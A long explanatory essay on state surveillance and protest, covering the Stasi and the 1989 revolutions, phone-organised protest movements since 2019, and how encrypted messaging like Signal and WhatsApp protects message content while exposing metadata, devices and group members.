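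The Stasi concentrated its staff and informers in the places where trouble might start. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the ministry's records, the branch that dealt with dissidents had nearly 1,500 full-time staff in October 1989. A Stasi report that June put the organised opposition at about 2,500 people in some 160 groups, so the branch had more than one staff member for every two activists, though it also dealt with churches, artists and officials. In the armed forces, the Stasi had 22,585 informers and security helpers in 1987 for nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff, according to the same archive.

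The Stasi penetrated the opposition groups thoroughly. Ibrahim Böhme and Wolfgang Schnur, who led two of the new parties that dissidents founded in the autumn of 1989, both turned out to have been informers. But informers had to attend meetings and do some of the work to be believed, so they also added to the opposition's membership.

The groups met on church premises and could duplicate newsletters by marking them for internal church use. In the May 1989 local elections, volunteers watched the count at hundreds of polling stations and showed that the official result, nearly 99 percent for the government's list, was false. This gave people outside the groups a concrete reason to distrust the government.

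The crowds that autumn were far larger than the groups the Stasi had infiltrated. The historian Mary Sarotte writes in Time that at least 100,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, forty times the number of activists in the June report. The Stasi had no reason to list most of them as opponents, and many may not have known until that month that they would march. Although the Stasi knew a great deal about what people were saying, it could not detect decisions they had not yet made.

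The Stasi's methods did not suit a crowd either. It preferred to prevent trouble quietly, by spreading damaging stories about people or blocking their education and careers, and each such operation took officers' time. Faced with 100,000 people in one street, the security forces in Leipzig could only shoot or give way, and they withdrew without using their weapons. Officers could also report that people were angry about shortages and the ban on travel, but the leadership could not solve those problems. On the night of 4 December, citizens occupied the Stasi's office in Suhl, and someone sprayed a rhyming German slogan on the wall telling the Stasi to get out because it was all over, according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Stasi raus*.

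This does not mean that the surveillance was harmless or useless to the regime. Lichter and colleagues found that it damaged trust for decades. Each of the Stasi's fifteen district offices decided how heavily to recruit informers, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers of them for reasons that had little to do with their residents. They compared such counties using a survey that followed East Germans from 1990 onwards. Where there were about 14 more informers per 10,000 people (one standard deviation), trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower in the 2000s. People there also earned about 84 euros a month less and spent more time unemployed.

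Those effects are small for any one person, and part of them may come from people reading their files after 1990 and learning who had informed on them. The survey also cannot show how much protest the informers prevented before 1989. But an exit option that depends on strangers trusting each other, as samizdat did, would have been harder to sustain in the counties with the most informers.

### Did Western television help?

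Most East Germans could pick up West German television, which gave them uncensored news every evening in their own language. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) summarises the usual account, which is that West German news spread the protests by showing viewers that others were protesting successfully. Sarotte gives the best example. Two activists secretly filmed the Leipzig march of 9 October and had the cassette smuggled to the West. She argues that more people found the courage to protest once they had seen the security forces retreat.

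Hills and distance blocked the West German television signal around Dresden and in parts of the north-east, which makes it possible to test whether the broadcasts encouraged protest. *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015), by the political scientists Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern, compares a map of signal strength with 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. After allowing for more than twenty differences between counties, they found that counties with West German television were no more likely to protest than those without it. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, reached a similar result for the uprising of June 1953, which observers at the time had blamed on an American radio station in Berlin. That revolt seems to have spread from town to town through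 social ties.

The comparison would miss any effect television could have had through word of mouth. If someone in Leipzig saw the film and telephoned a cousin in Dresden, both cities would have had the news within a day, and the comparison would show no difference between them. So Sarotte may be right about the film, but having the channel at home does not seem to have made people more likely to march.

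West German television may have helped the East German government before the crisis. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89. About 65 percent of respondents outside the Dresden district watched West German television daily, while 64 percent of those in the district never watched it. People who disliked the government may have been keener to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers directly would mislead. Comparing people by where they lived avoids most of this problem, since East Germans very rarely moved.

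On that comparison, watching West German television raised support for the regime by roughly 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It also made people happier with their leisure time, which probably explains the added support, since most viewers watched for entertainment. Applications for exit visas were also higher in the Dresden district, where reception was poor, at 16.4 per 1,000 residents in 1988 against an average of 7.5 across the eight districts in the survey. The result depends heavily on that one district, although a smaller sample from Greifswald in the north-east, which also had poor reception, agreed with it. It is the best evidence for the worry that a comfortable alternative keeps people quiet. The effect did not last, since viewers were joining protest marches by the autumn of 1989.

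### Romania, where almost nobody organised

The Romanian government left underground networks much less room. In 1977 the writer Paul Goma gathered about 200 signatures in support of human rights, and within months he was in exile. In 1979 the police broke up an independent trade union soon after workers founded it. From 1983 anyone who owned a typewriter had to register it with the police and supply a sample of its type, so that the police could trace anonymous leaflets to the machine. In November 1987 thousands of workers in Brașov stormed the local party headquarters, but they had no underground press to spread the news to other cities or keep the organisers in touch, and the revolt ended the same day.

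Two years later a revolt did spread. In December 1989 parishioners in Timișoara gathered to stop the authorities from evicting their pastor, and soldiers fired on the demonstrations that followed. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled since 1965, called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had support. The crowd jeered him live on state television, and millions of people discovered at the same moment that others hated him too. The army changed sides the next day. Soldiers shot Ceaușescu and his wife on 25 December. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after he had fled.

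A ruler can therefore lose power in ten days without a real underground. Romanians already had grievances but lacked proof that others shared them, and Ceaușescu himself gave them that proof.

### The other causes of 1989

The *Chronicle* began in 1968, Charter 77 in 1977 and Poland's underground press in the 1970s, so none of them can explain why so many governments gave way in 1989. The obvious candidate is a change in Soviet policy, which affected all of those governments at once. Soviet troops had crushed the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956, and had led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe, and during 1989 he made it increasingly clear that the rest would not rescue his allies. Soviet tanks had saved the East German regime in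 1953, when the Stasi was still small. By 1989 the Stasi was enormous, but the regime could no longer rely on Soviet tanks.

Debt weakened several governments and gave the Polish opposition something to bargain with. Poland owed Western creditors about $40 billion, and its leaders wanted Solidarity to share the blame for the price rises and cuts they were planning. Western governments had also tied better economic relations to the release of political prisoners, and the United States lifted its last sanctions on Poland in 1987, after a 1986 amnesty. East Germany's planning chief warned the leadership that just stopping the growth of foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent, but the warning came on 30 October 1989, three weeks after the march in Leipzig. Romania had paid off its foreign debt that spring by exporting food and rationing heat, which left its people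 cold, hungry and readier to revolt.

The Catholic Church is harder to separate from the underground, because it was Poland's largest piece of parallel infrastructure. It had its own buildings, staff and foreign contacts, and the government did not dare to close it. Millions of people turned out for the Polish pope, John Paul II, in 1979 and saw how many of them there were. Churches later housed lectures and plays and distributed aid, and bishops helped bring the government and the opposition together for talks. Without that shelter, the underground would probably have been smaller and poorer. However, Czechoslovakia's government fell faster than Poland's even though its churches were much weaker.

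Open borders mattered most in East Germany. Hungary began letting East Germans cross into Austria freely on 11 September 1989, and tens of thousands had left within weeks. The Leipzig protests grew that month. But Poland had already held its election by then, so the open border did not start that year's revolutions.

North Korea is the hardest case for the view that these outside causes were enough. It lost its Soviet aid at the start of the 1990s and then suffered a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The regime survived, and outsiders could identify no organised opposition. Unlike the East German government, though, it had never relied on foreign troops to put down its own people, so it could still protect itself from them after the Soviet withdrawal.

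The underground had more influence on what came after communism than on when it ended. In the Polish election of June 1989, Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate, and the editors of *Tygodnik Mazowsze* had already started a legal daily, *Gazeta Wyborcza*. Havel became president of Czechoslovakia that December. In Romania, where nobody had built an opposition, power went to a group led by Ion Iliescu, a former senior communist. East Germany was an exception. Its dissidents had done much of the groundwork for the protests, but most voters wanted rapid unification and turned to the West German parties. In the free election of March 1990, the alliance that included the best-known dissident groups won 2.9 percent of the vote.

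## Have protest movements with encrypted phones done better?

Protesters with smartphones have a worse record than the protesters of 1989. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence succeeded up to 65 percent of the time in the 1990s and less than 34 percent of the time after 2010. Of six large movements since 2019 that organised by phone with broadly similar tools, two brought down a prime minister, one may have hastened a change of policy, and three lost.

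| | Main tools | How the authorities identified people | Army and police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, from June 2019 | Telegram groups, the forum LIHKG | Arrests at protests, then searches of phones | Police stayed loyal, with Beijing behind them | Government dropped its extradition bill, then Beijing imposed a security law |
| Belarus, from August 2020 | Telegram channels with editors abroad | Street checks of phones, photographs and video | Some officers resigned, but units held | President stayed |
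| Myanmar, from February 2021 | Facebook, then VPNs and Signal | Phone searches at checkpoints, wanted lists on television | Thousands deserted, but the army held | Civil war |
| China, November 2022 | VPNs, Telegram, Twitter, AirDrop | Phone-mast records, cameras, phone checks | No visible split | Government lifted most Covid controls within weeks |
| Bangladesh, July to August 2024 | Facebook, WhatsApp | Raids on student districts, phone checks | Police fired on crowds, but the army finally would not | Prime minister fled |
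| Nepal, September 2025 | TikTok, VPNs, Discord | Video of arson, after the government had fallen | Police fired on crowds, but the army did not save the government | Prime minister resigned |

### What the phones gave away

Much of this organising lacked the end-to-end encryption that Signal uses. Telegram encrypts its groups and channels only between the phone and its servers, so the company could read them. Protesters in Hong Kong liked it because thousands of strangers could join a group under false names, but police officers could join the same way. In August 2019 local engineers showed that anyone who saved a long list of phone numbers as contacts could see which of them belonged to a group's members, including members who had hidden their numbers. Telegram then added a setting to prevent this.

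Young Belarusian exiles in Warsaw ran a Telegram channel called Nexta, which had about two million subscribers in a country of some nine million. After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, it told people where and when to march. Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled since 1994, cut off most of the internet for three days but could not reach the editors. The number of subscribers made individuals hard to identify, but police could stop them and ask to see their phones. Courts later labelled Nexta and many other channels extremist, which made a subscription grounds for arrest.

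Soldiers in Myanmar also searched phones. The army blocked Facebook three days after its coup, and when people moved to VPNs and Signal, soldiers at checkpoints checked phones for those apps and for pictures of demonstrations.

China's protests followed a fire that killed ten people in Ürümqi, which was under Covid restrictions. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper and sent videos through VPNs to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy. He posted them on Twitter, where other people in China could see them, much as Radio Liberty had read samizdat back to Soviet listeners. Within days the Beijing police were calling people whose phones had connected to masts near the protest, including some who had covered their faces throughout. AirDrop passes files directly between nearby iPhones, but in 2024 Beijing officials announced that a forensic institute had recovered senders' phone numbers and email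 addresses from the logs of receiving phones.

The police seem to have had little need to break end-to-end encryption in any of the six cases. In Hong Kong they made more than 10,000 arrests, many of them on the spot, and examined about 3,700 phones in the first six months.

The danger from such records also depends on who wins. In late July 2024 Bangladeshi detectives detained six student coordinators and had them read a statement on video calling off the protests. Other coordinators rejected it, and the government fell a week later. Most Bangladeshi and Nepali protesters had little to fear from old messages after their governments fell, whereas the police in Hong Kong and Belarus had years to go through protesters' messages.

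### Does a social network cause protest?

Cities with many social media users tend to be younger and richer, so they might protest more anyway. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) avoids this problem by using the history of VK, the Russian equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while at Saint Petersburg State University and approved the first accounts himself. The early users were mostly fellow students, who told their friends at home about it. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore had more VK users in 2011, but sending more students a few years earlier or later had no such effect.

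In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Across 625 cities, a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. About 13 percent of the cities had a protest that weekend.

VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry agree on a time and place. It did not turn people against the government. Where more people used it, the ruling party won more votes, and fewer people told a pre-election survey that they were ready to protest. Its effect on protest was larger in big cities and appeared only above a certain number of users. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. West German television had also made its viewers more content, but it did not measurably increase protest in 1989, perhaps because viewers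 could not use it to communicate with one another.

The size of the effect is less certain than it looked in 2020, though its direction still looks sound. *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that the same researchers had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right ones, students' home towns barely predicted VK use in the original model. The F-statistic, the usual measure of that link's strength, fell from 11 to 0.7, and economists generally want at least 10. Enikolopov and colleagues say this happened because the model included each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg, which are so similar across Russia that it could hardly separate them. When they used road distances instead, the link was strong again and the conclusions held. In both versions, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests.

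The protests also surprised the Russian government. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary by the three researchers, warns that a government expecting this effect may censor or manipulate the network. The Russian government did adapt. By Durov's account, he lost his position at VK in 2014 after refusing to give the security service data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups. He had already founded Telegram by then.

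### More campaigns, fewer wins

Chenoweth counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence, 325 of them mainly nonviolent. A campaign counts as successful if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak. More than 40 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in every decade from the 1960s until about 2010, when the rate dropped.

Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent movements relied more on marches and less on strikes, and more than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. They also organised online, which gathers a crowd quickly but makes surveillance easier and leaves the crowd without an organisation that can plan and negotiate.

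Governments may also have become better at defeating their opponents. Armed campaigns have won only 8 percent of the time since 2010, and relying too heavily on marches cannot explain their losses. But their success rate had been falling since the 1970s, long before smartphones.

Another possibility is that phones made it easier to start campaigns that had little chance of success. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, against 60 in the decade before. Suppose five movements begin in a decade and three win. If phones allow five more to begin, and all five lose, the success rate falls from 60 to 30 percent even though phones haven't reduced any movement's chances. The average movement's size would probably fall too. Chenoweth's figures can't distinguish this from digital organising making movements weaker.

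The count also leaves out some fast movements. In a talk at Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth said the campaigns in the data had about a thousand people and lasted more than a week. Nepal's uprising brought down the prime minister in two days, so it might not qualify. A protest that police crushed in an afternoon wouldn't qualify either.

Other researchers have challenged an older and better-known claim from this work, that nonviolent campaigns do much better than armed ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found misreported results, and estimates that changed when they modestly adjusted the models. The claim that success rates have fallen over time is simpler and rests on counting, but it still depends on judgements about what to count. Chenoweth's own research group, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, says on its website that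 mass movements for democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The group doesn't explain how that fits with a success rate of about a third.

More recently, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) reported in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 were more than twice as likely to succeed when young people made up over half of the front line than when they made up under a tenth. Campaigns with many young people also faced harsher repression.

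### Do cameras stop protests from starting?

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and the technology seems to reduce later unrest somewhat. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched news records of unrest with police contracts in China's prefectures, which are cities with their surrounding districts. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in facial recognition contracts in the next quarter.

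The effect of the purchases is harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police cannot control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether a city has protests too. Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, it had about half the effect. Cameras without the software made no measurable difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other government departments.

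Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This bears directly on the idea that exit options protect people by using up officers' time.

The main estimate is barely distinguishable from zero in its simplest form, but somewhat clearer after adjusting for population. The unrest records come from news reports, so police who bought better software might also have been better at keeping protests out of the news. This explanation is less likely because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Evidence based on weather is about people who might or might not turn out on a given day, and they may be the easiest to deter. Beraja and colleagues also say their results do not mean that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

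In November 2022, people protested in Shanghai and Beijing, two of the most heavily watched cities in the world. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, argues that surveillance systems stop protests before they form, and cites research showing that 11 African governments have spent over $2 billion on them. The essay does not test the claim, and Kenya fits it poorly. Nairobi has had a large police camera network for about a decade, yet young Kenyans protested there in large numbers in both 2024 and 2025. Security forces killed dozens of people each year and abducted many activists. Surveillance may do more to help police find people after a protest than to deter them from protesting.

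### Staying power or soldiers?

Chenoweth's account suggests that phones help a movement start but not last. But the longest-lasting movements among the six did not win. Hong Kong's protests lasted more than half a year and Belarusians marched almost every Sunday into November, while Bangladesh's movement won in about five weeks.

A narrower version of the idea fits better, that the movements lacked someone who could make a deal. Hong Kong's leader announced in September 2019 that she would withdraw the extradition bill, but by then protesters had five demands and nobody had the authority to settle for less. Solidarity had Lech Wałęsa to negotiate for it. In Bangladesh, well-known student leaders told the army they would accept the economist Muhammad Yunus as head of an interim government. Known leaders are easier to arrest, as the detectives' video showed, but a movement that stays anonymous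 to protect itself can be harder to bargain with.

Nepal's protesters, who had no leaders, debated and voted on an interim prime minister on a Discord server that more than 100,000 people joined. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office three days after the old government fell. Nobody could check that the voters were Nepali or that each voted once, but the army and the president needed someone to negotiate with.

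The other explanation, that soldiers decide these contests and the tools matter little, fits all six cases. Bangladesh's army chief was related by marriage to the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, but on 4 August 2024 he and his generals decided not to fire on civilians, and she fled the next day. The UN's human rights chief later said that his office had warned the army that a crackdown could lead to its removal from peacekeeping missions. In Nepal, police killed 19 people on the first day, and on the second the army did little to defend the government. Everywhere else the security forces held together, as Iran's did in January 2026.

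On its own, this explanation is close to saying that governments fall when nobody defends them. It is more useful if we can tell beforehand which governments' soldiers will refuse to defend them. Hong Kong's police answered ultimately to Beijing, which no crowd in Hong Kong could threaten. Russia promised Lukashenko police reinforcements and a $1.5 billion loan. In Myanmar, the army was the government. The generals in Bangladesh and Nepal could let a prime minister fall and keep their own positions.

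Phones may still affect whether soldiers defect. Larger crowds make defections more likely, according to Chenoweth, and the VK study suggests that social networks make crowds larger. In Bangladesh, video of police killing a student, Abu Sayed, spread across the country and brought out people who cared little about the original dispute over government jobs. But protesters in Hong Kong and Belarus used the internet to publish police officers' names and home addresses, which probably gave those officers more reason to fear a protester victory. Six cases are too few to say whether phones do more to encourage defections or to discourage them.

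Withdrawing labour could put more direct pressure on a ruler. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's finding that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. In February 2020 Hong Kong's hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and it shut all but three crossings. Belarusian factory workers walked out in August 2020, but the strikes faded as managers sacked people and police arrested the organisers. The largest of these strikes was in Myanmar, where hundreds of thousands of teachers, doctors, railway workers and officials stopped working for the new government. The generals let schools and hospitals run short of staff and kept paying their soldiers, partly with money from gas exports.

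## What does encrypted messaging hide, and what does it leave exposed?

Police in Hong Kong and Myanmar read protesters' messages mostly by taking their phones. To see what encryption protects and what it doesn't, suppose Ana, a nurse, uses Signal to tell her colleague Ben that a strike meeting starts at six on Friday.

### From Ana's phone to Ben's

Ana and Ben first had to register their phone numbers, which Signal checks by sending a code in an ordinary text message. The phone company carries that text, so it can list everyone who signs up. A government that controls the company can also read the code and use it to register Ana's number on its own phone. In April 2016 someone took over the Telegram accounts of two Russian opposition activists in roughly this way. One of them, Oleg Kozlovsky, said his phone company had switched off his text messages that night. Telegram keeps most chats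 on its servers, so an intruder can read old ones. An intruder on Signal would find an empty account, and Ben's app would warn him that Ana's security code had changed. Ana can also set a PIN that prevents the takeover.

The two phones then have to agree on a secret key, although other people's machines carry everything they send. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976, which can be shown with small numbers. Ana and Ben openly agree on 5 and 23. Ana secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 8. Ben secretly picks 15, does the same and sends back 19. Ana raises 19 to the 6th power, Ben raises 8 to the 15th, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is their secret key. An eavesdropper knows 5, 23, 8 and 19, but to reach 2 he has to work back from 8 to Ana's 6, or from 19 to Ben's 15. He can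 do that here by trying every possibility, but at the sizes apps use, the best published methods would take today's computers far longer than a lifetime. Signal uses a version called X25519, which replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve.

Ben's phone may be off when Ana writes, so every phone leaves some public keys, the equivalents of Ben's 19, on the server in advance. WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol, and *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the three kinds of key its server stores: a permanent key that identifies the phone, a key that the phone replaces every month, and a batch of single-use keys. Ana's phone fetches a set of Ben's keys and combines them with its own. At this point the phone company can see only that Ana's phone has connected to Signal, but Signal's server could record that Ana is about to write to Ben.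 A dishonest server could also give her a false key, then intercept and read the conversation. Ana and Ben can rule this out by comparing a number in the app when they next meet, though few people do.

Once the phones share a secret, they put it through a one-way function before every message to produce a key for that message and a new secret for the next one. They then delete the old ones. Nobody can run the function backwards, so police who take Ben's phone on Saturday cannot rebuild Friday's key. The phones also carry out a new key exchange each time the conversation changes direction, so a spy who copied the keys on Monday is locked out soon after Ana and Ben have both replied. These measures protect Ana's message if somebody has intercepted and stored it, but they don't protect the copy on Ben's phone, so a timer that deletes messages may protect her more.

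Signal's server holds the encrypted message until Ben's phone connects, and needs his account to deliver it. The information a state can then get depends on what the company keeps. When an American grand jury demanded records on two phone numbers in 2016, Signal's developers could supply only the dates when an account was opened for one of them and when it last connected. WhatsApp can give investigators much more. In 2018 American agents who suspected Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official, of leaking to BuzzFeed News obtained a live record of her encrypted messaging, reportedly on WhatsApp. It showed that she and a reporter exchanged about 70 messages in some twenty minutes after midnight, soon after a story had appeared. When agents arrested her, they found the messages on her phone.

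Unencrypted services can hand over the content of messages as well. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) describes the case of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska woman who went to prison for two years after helping her daughter have an abortion. Key evidence came from Facebook Messenger chats that Meta gave the police. Meta began encrypting Messenger end to end by default in December 2023.

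Since 2018 Signal has also had a feature called sealed sender, which lets people send messages without telling the server who they are. Ana's message still names Ben as the recipient, but her phone delivers it without logging in and puts proof of her identity inside the encrypted part, which only Ben's phone can read. To keep out spam, the server requires a token that Ana's phone can produce only because Ben's phone has shared a key with her.

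The server still has the internet address the message came from, and Ana's phone uses the same address when it logs in to collect her messages, so the address can identify her. A VPN or Tor would hide it, but timing can also identify her. Ben's phone automatically sends a receipt when the message arrives, so a server operator can look for the account that always gets something a moment after Ben does. In 2021 Ian Martiny and colleagues showed that this could link two people after as few as five messages. Signal says it doesn't keep such records, and the 2016 case supports this, but a government that took over the servers could start keeping them. An outsider who watches only the network can sometimes use timing to work out who belongs to a group.

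### Who has the app, and when they are awake

WhatsApp shows users which people in their address book have accounts, so its servers have to reveal whether a given number is registered. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Gegenhuber and colleagues checked about 63 billion numbers, a somewhat trimmed list of every plausible mobile number in 245 countries. They sent the queries from one university server without disguising themselves. WhatsApp answered more than 100 million an hour and did not block them, and they found 3.5 billion accounts. At that speed, a government could check a country with 50 million mobile numbers in half an hour.

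China, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea officially banned WhatsApp when Gegenhuber and colleagues began counting its accounts. The researchers found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers, 1.6 million in Myanmar, almost 60 million in Iran and five in North Korea. Iran's ban had failed, since the accounts equalled two thirds of the population, and the government lifted it two days after the first count. An Iranian user was hard to single out among so many. In China only about one person in 600 had an account, so a list of them would be short enough for the police to work through, and Chinese authorities have detained Muslim women for using WhatsApp. A Chinese number doesn't show where its owner is, however, and some of those 2.3 million people probably live abroad.

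The servers also gave out profile pictures, which 57 percent of users had left visible to everyone. Gegenhuber and colleagues downloaded 77 million of them from American and Canadian numbers within hours. In a sample of 500,000, software detected a face in about two thirds. With such a collection, police could match a face in a crowd to a phone number.

Gegenhuber and colleagues first reported WhatsApp's weak limits on queries to Meta in September 2024, but Meta began serious talks only at the end of August 2025, days before the researchers planned to publish. By early October it had capped how many different people one account can look up. Nobody has shown that a government exploited the weak limits before then, though nothing would have stopped one. A government that runs its own phone companies would have gained less, because it can already see which numbers receive WhatsApp's registration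 codes.

Delivery receipts also revealed people's daily routines. Some kinds of message, such as a reaction to a message that doesn't exist, make the recipient's phone send a receipt without showing him anything. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that a stranger who knew only a phone number could send these continually and time the receipts. The timing shows whether a device is active, and each of a person's devices answers separately, so his office computer and phone together give a fair picture of his day. Other researchers have used the delay to guess where a phone is. Gegenhuber's doctoral thesis, *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026), counts this among the leaks that make silent monitoring possible.

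An officer with the phone numbers of a hospital's staff might notice that eight phones stopped responding at six on Friday. That would not prove the eight had met, but he would know whom to question. He has to send each phone a steady stream of messages, so the method suits a watch list better than a whole population.

### Getting the message from the phone

Police usually attack an endpoint, meaning the device, or the person holding it, where a message is readable.

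In February 2024 Serbian police stopped the journalist Slaviša Milanov and had him leave his phone at the station's reception. Amnesty International later examined the phone and found that someone had unlocked it with a tool from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells to police forces, and installed spyware called NoviSpy. The spyware could take screenshots, so it could copy Signal messages after the phone had decrypted them.

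More expensive spyware can infect a phone without anyone having physical access to it. In 2019, customers of the Israeli company NSO Group targeted about 1,400 people through WhatsApp's calling feature, and the victims didn't have to answer the call. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that state agencies had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Where the targets were opposition politicians, this was a serious abuse, but it reached only about one Pole in 65,000. Cost limits this kind of spying, and AI could loosen that limit by finding flaws in phones more cheaply, although phone makers can use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

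Group chats are even more exposed, because messages can leak through any member or their device. According to records published by The Guardian, the FBI obtained messages in the spring of 2025 from a Signal group of New Yorkers who observed immigration hearings. The records credited a source with good access. In March 2025, the American national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. Signal's encryption worked as designed both times. Google also reported in 2025 that hackers linked to Russia were tricking Ukrainian soldiers into scanning codes that connected their Signal accounts to the hackers' devices, which then received every new message.

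An informer in an encrypted chat can export thousands of messages, and an AI system can list the people and plans in them within minutes. At a Polish underground paper, an informer had to remember what he saw and report it to an officer who had time to listen. One careless member therefore does a group more harm than he used to.

An AI assistant on a phone or computer can become an endpoint that nobody in the conversation chose. Microsoft's Recall feature takes screenshots every few seconds so that a Windows user can search them later. After heavy criticism, Microsoft delayed it and made it optional, and in May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. If Ben turns on an assistant that summarises his messages, it will also summarise the messages Ana sends him, whatever settings she has chosen on her own phone.

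The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) that most phones are too weak to run the best models, so AI assistants will often send private text to a company's servers. Apple processes such requests on locked-down machines that are supposed to keep nothing. Green considers this protection much weaker than encryption, though much better than what most companies offer.

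Green's larger worry is that a government could demand the right to question any assistant capable of reading everything on a phone, even one that otherwise sends nothing out. Police could ask the assistants on millions of phones whether their owners had discussed a strike, without any officer reading a message. Proposed laws that would make apps scan private messages could also expose private conversations. Green was describing a risk, and his examples were proposals rather than actual cases. Government access of this kind would remove the protection that ordinary people get from the expense of hacking each phone.

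### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 American officials said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so apps can't remove them with an ordinary software patch and have to change algorithms.

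The companies and agencies did not name the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and nobody has said how much an attack would cost. The companies said the American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Valsorda tries to work out which algorithms are affected from the NSA's list of what operators should find and replace. The list covers 256-bit elliptic curves but not larger ones, and the NSA still accepts RSA, an older method, with long enough keys. Valsorda concludes that the 256-bit curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In the example with small numbers, this would mean a shortcut from 8 back to Ana's 6. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia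 University reads the list much the same way, and infers from the treatment of RSA that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and longer RSA keys, so the advisory might have looked the same without a new attack on the small curves. Hurst is right that the public wording cannot settle whether there is such an attack. But the agencies have confirmed that something in use is weaker than expected, and the 256-bit curves are among the most widely used cryptographic methods, so anyone with dangerous secrets should plan as if Valsorda were correct.

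Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that people need not worry about their bank accounts, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". This is less comforting to Ana, whose opponent is a state. Her government would have to find the method itself or get it from an ally, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

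Her government can also record her encrypted messages now and read them later if it learns to break the encryption. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. Bellovin thinks this matters mainly to agencies that need to keep secrets for 75 years and that most people can ignore it, but it also matters to people whose government might arrest them for an old message. If the typical dictatorship now lasts nearly 25 years, a government that learns to break X25519 in ten could spend the next fifteen reading what people wrote in 2026. Old recordings are more useful to an entrenched regime because the people who made them are still in power.

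The changing keys would make this laborious. Each new exchange between Ana's phone and Ben's builds on the ones before it, so an eavesdropper would need a recording from the start of their conversation and have to break each exchange in turn. If each attempt takes a lot of computing, he can do this to only a few people. Nobody outside the companies and agencies knows whether the undisclosed method has to break each conversation separately, or whether one large calculation would open many at once.

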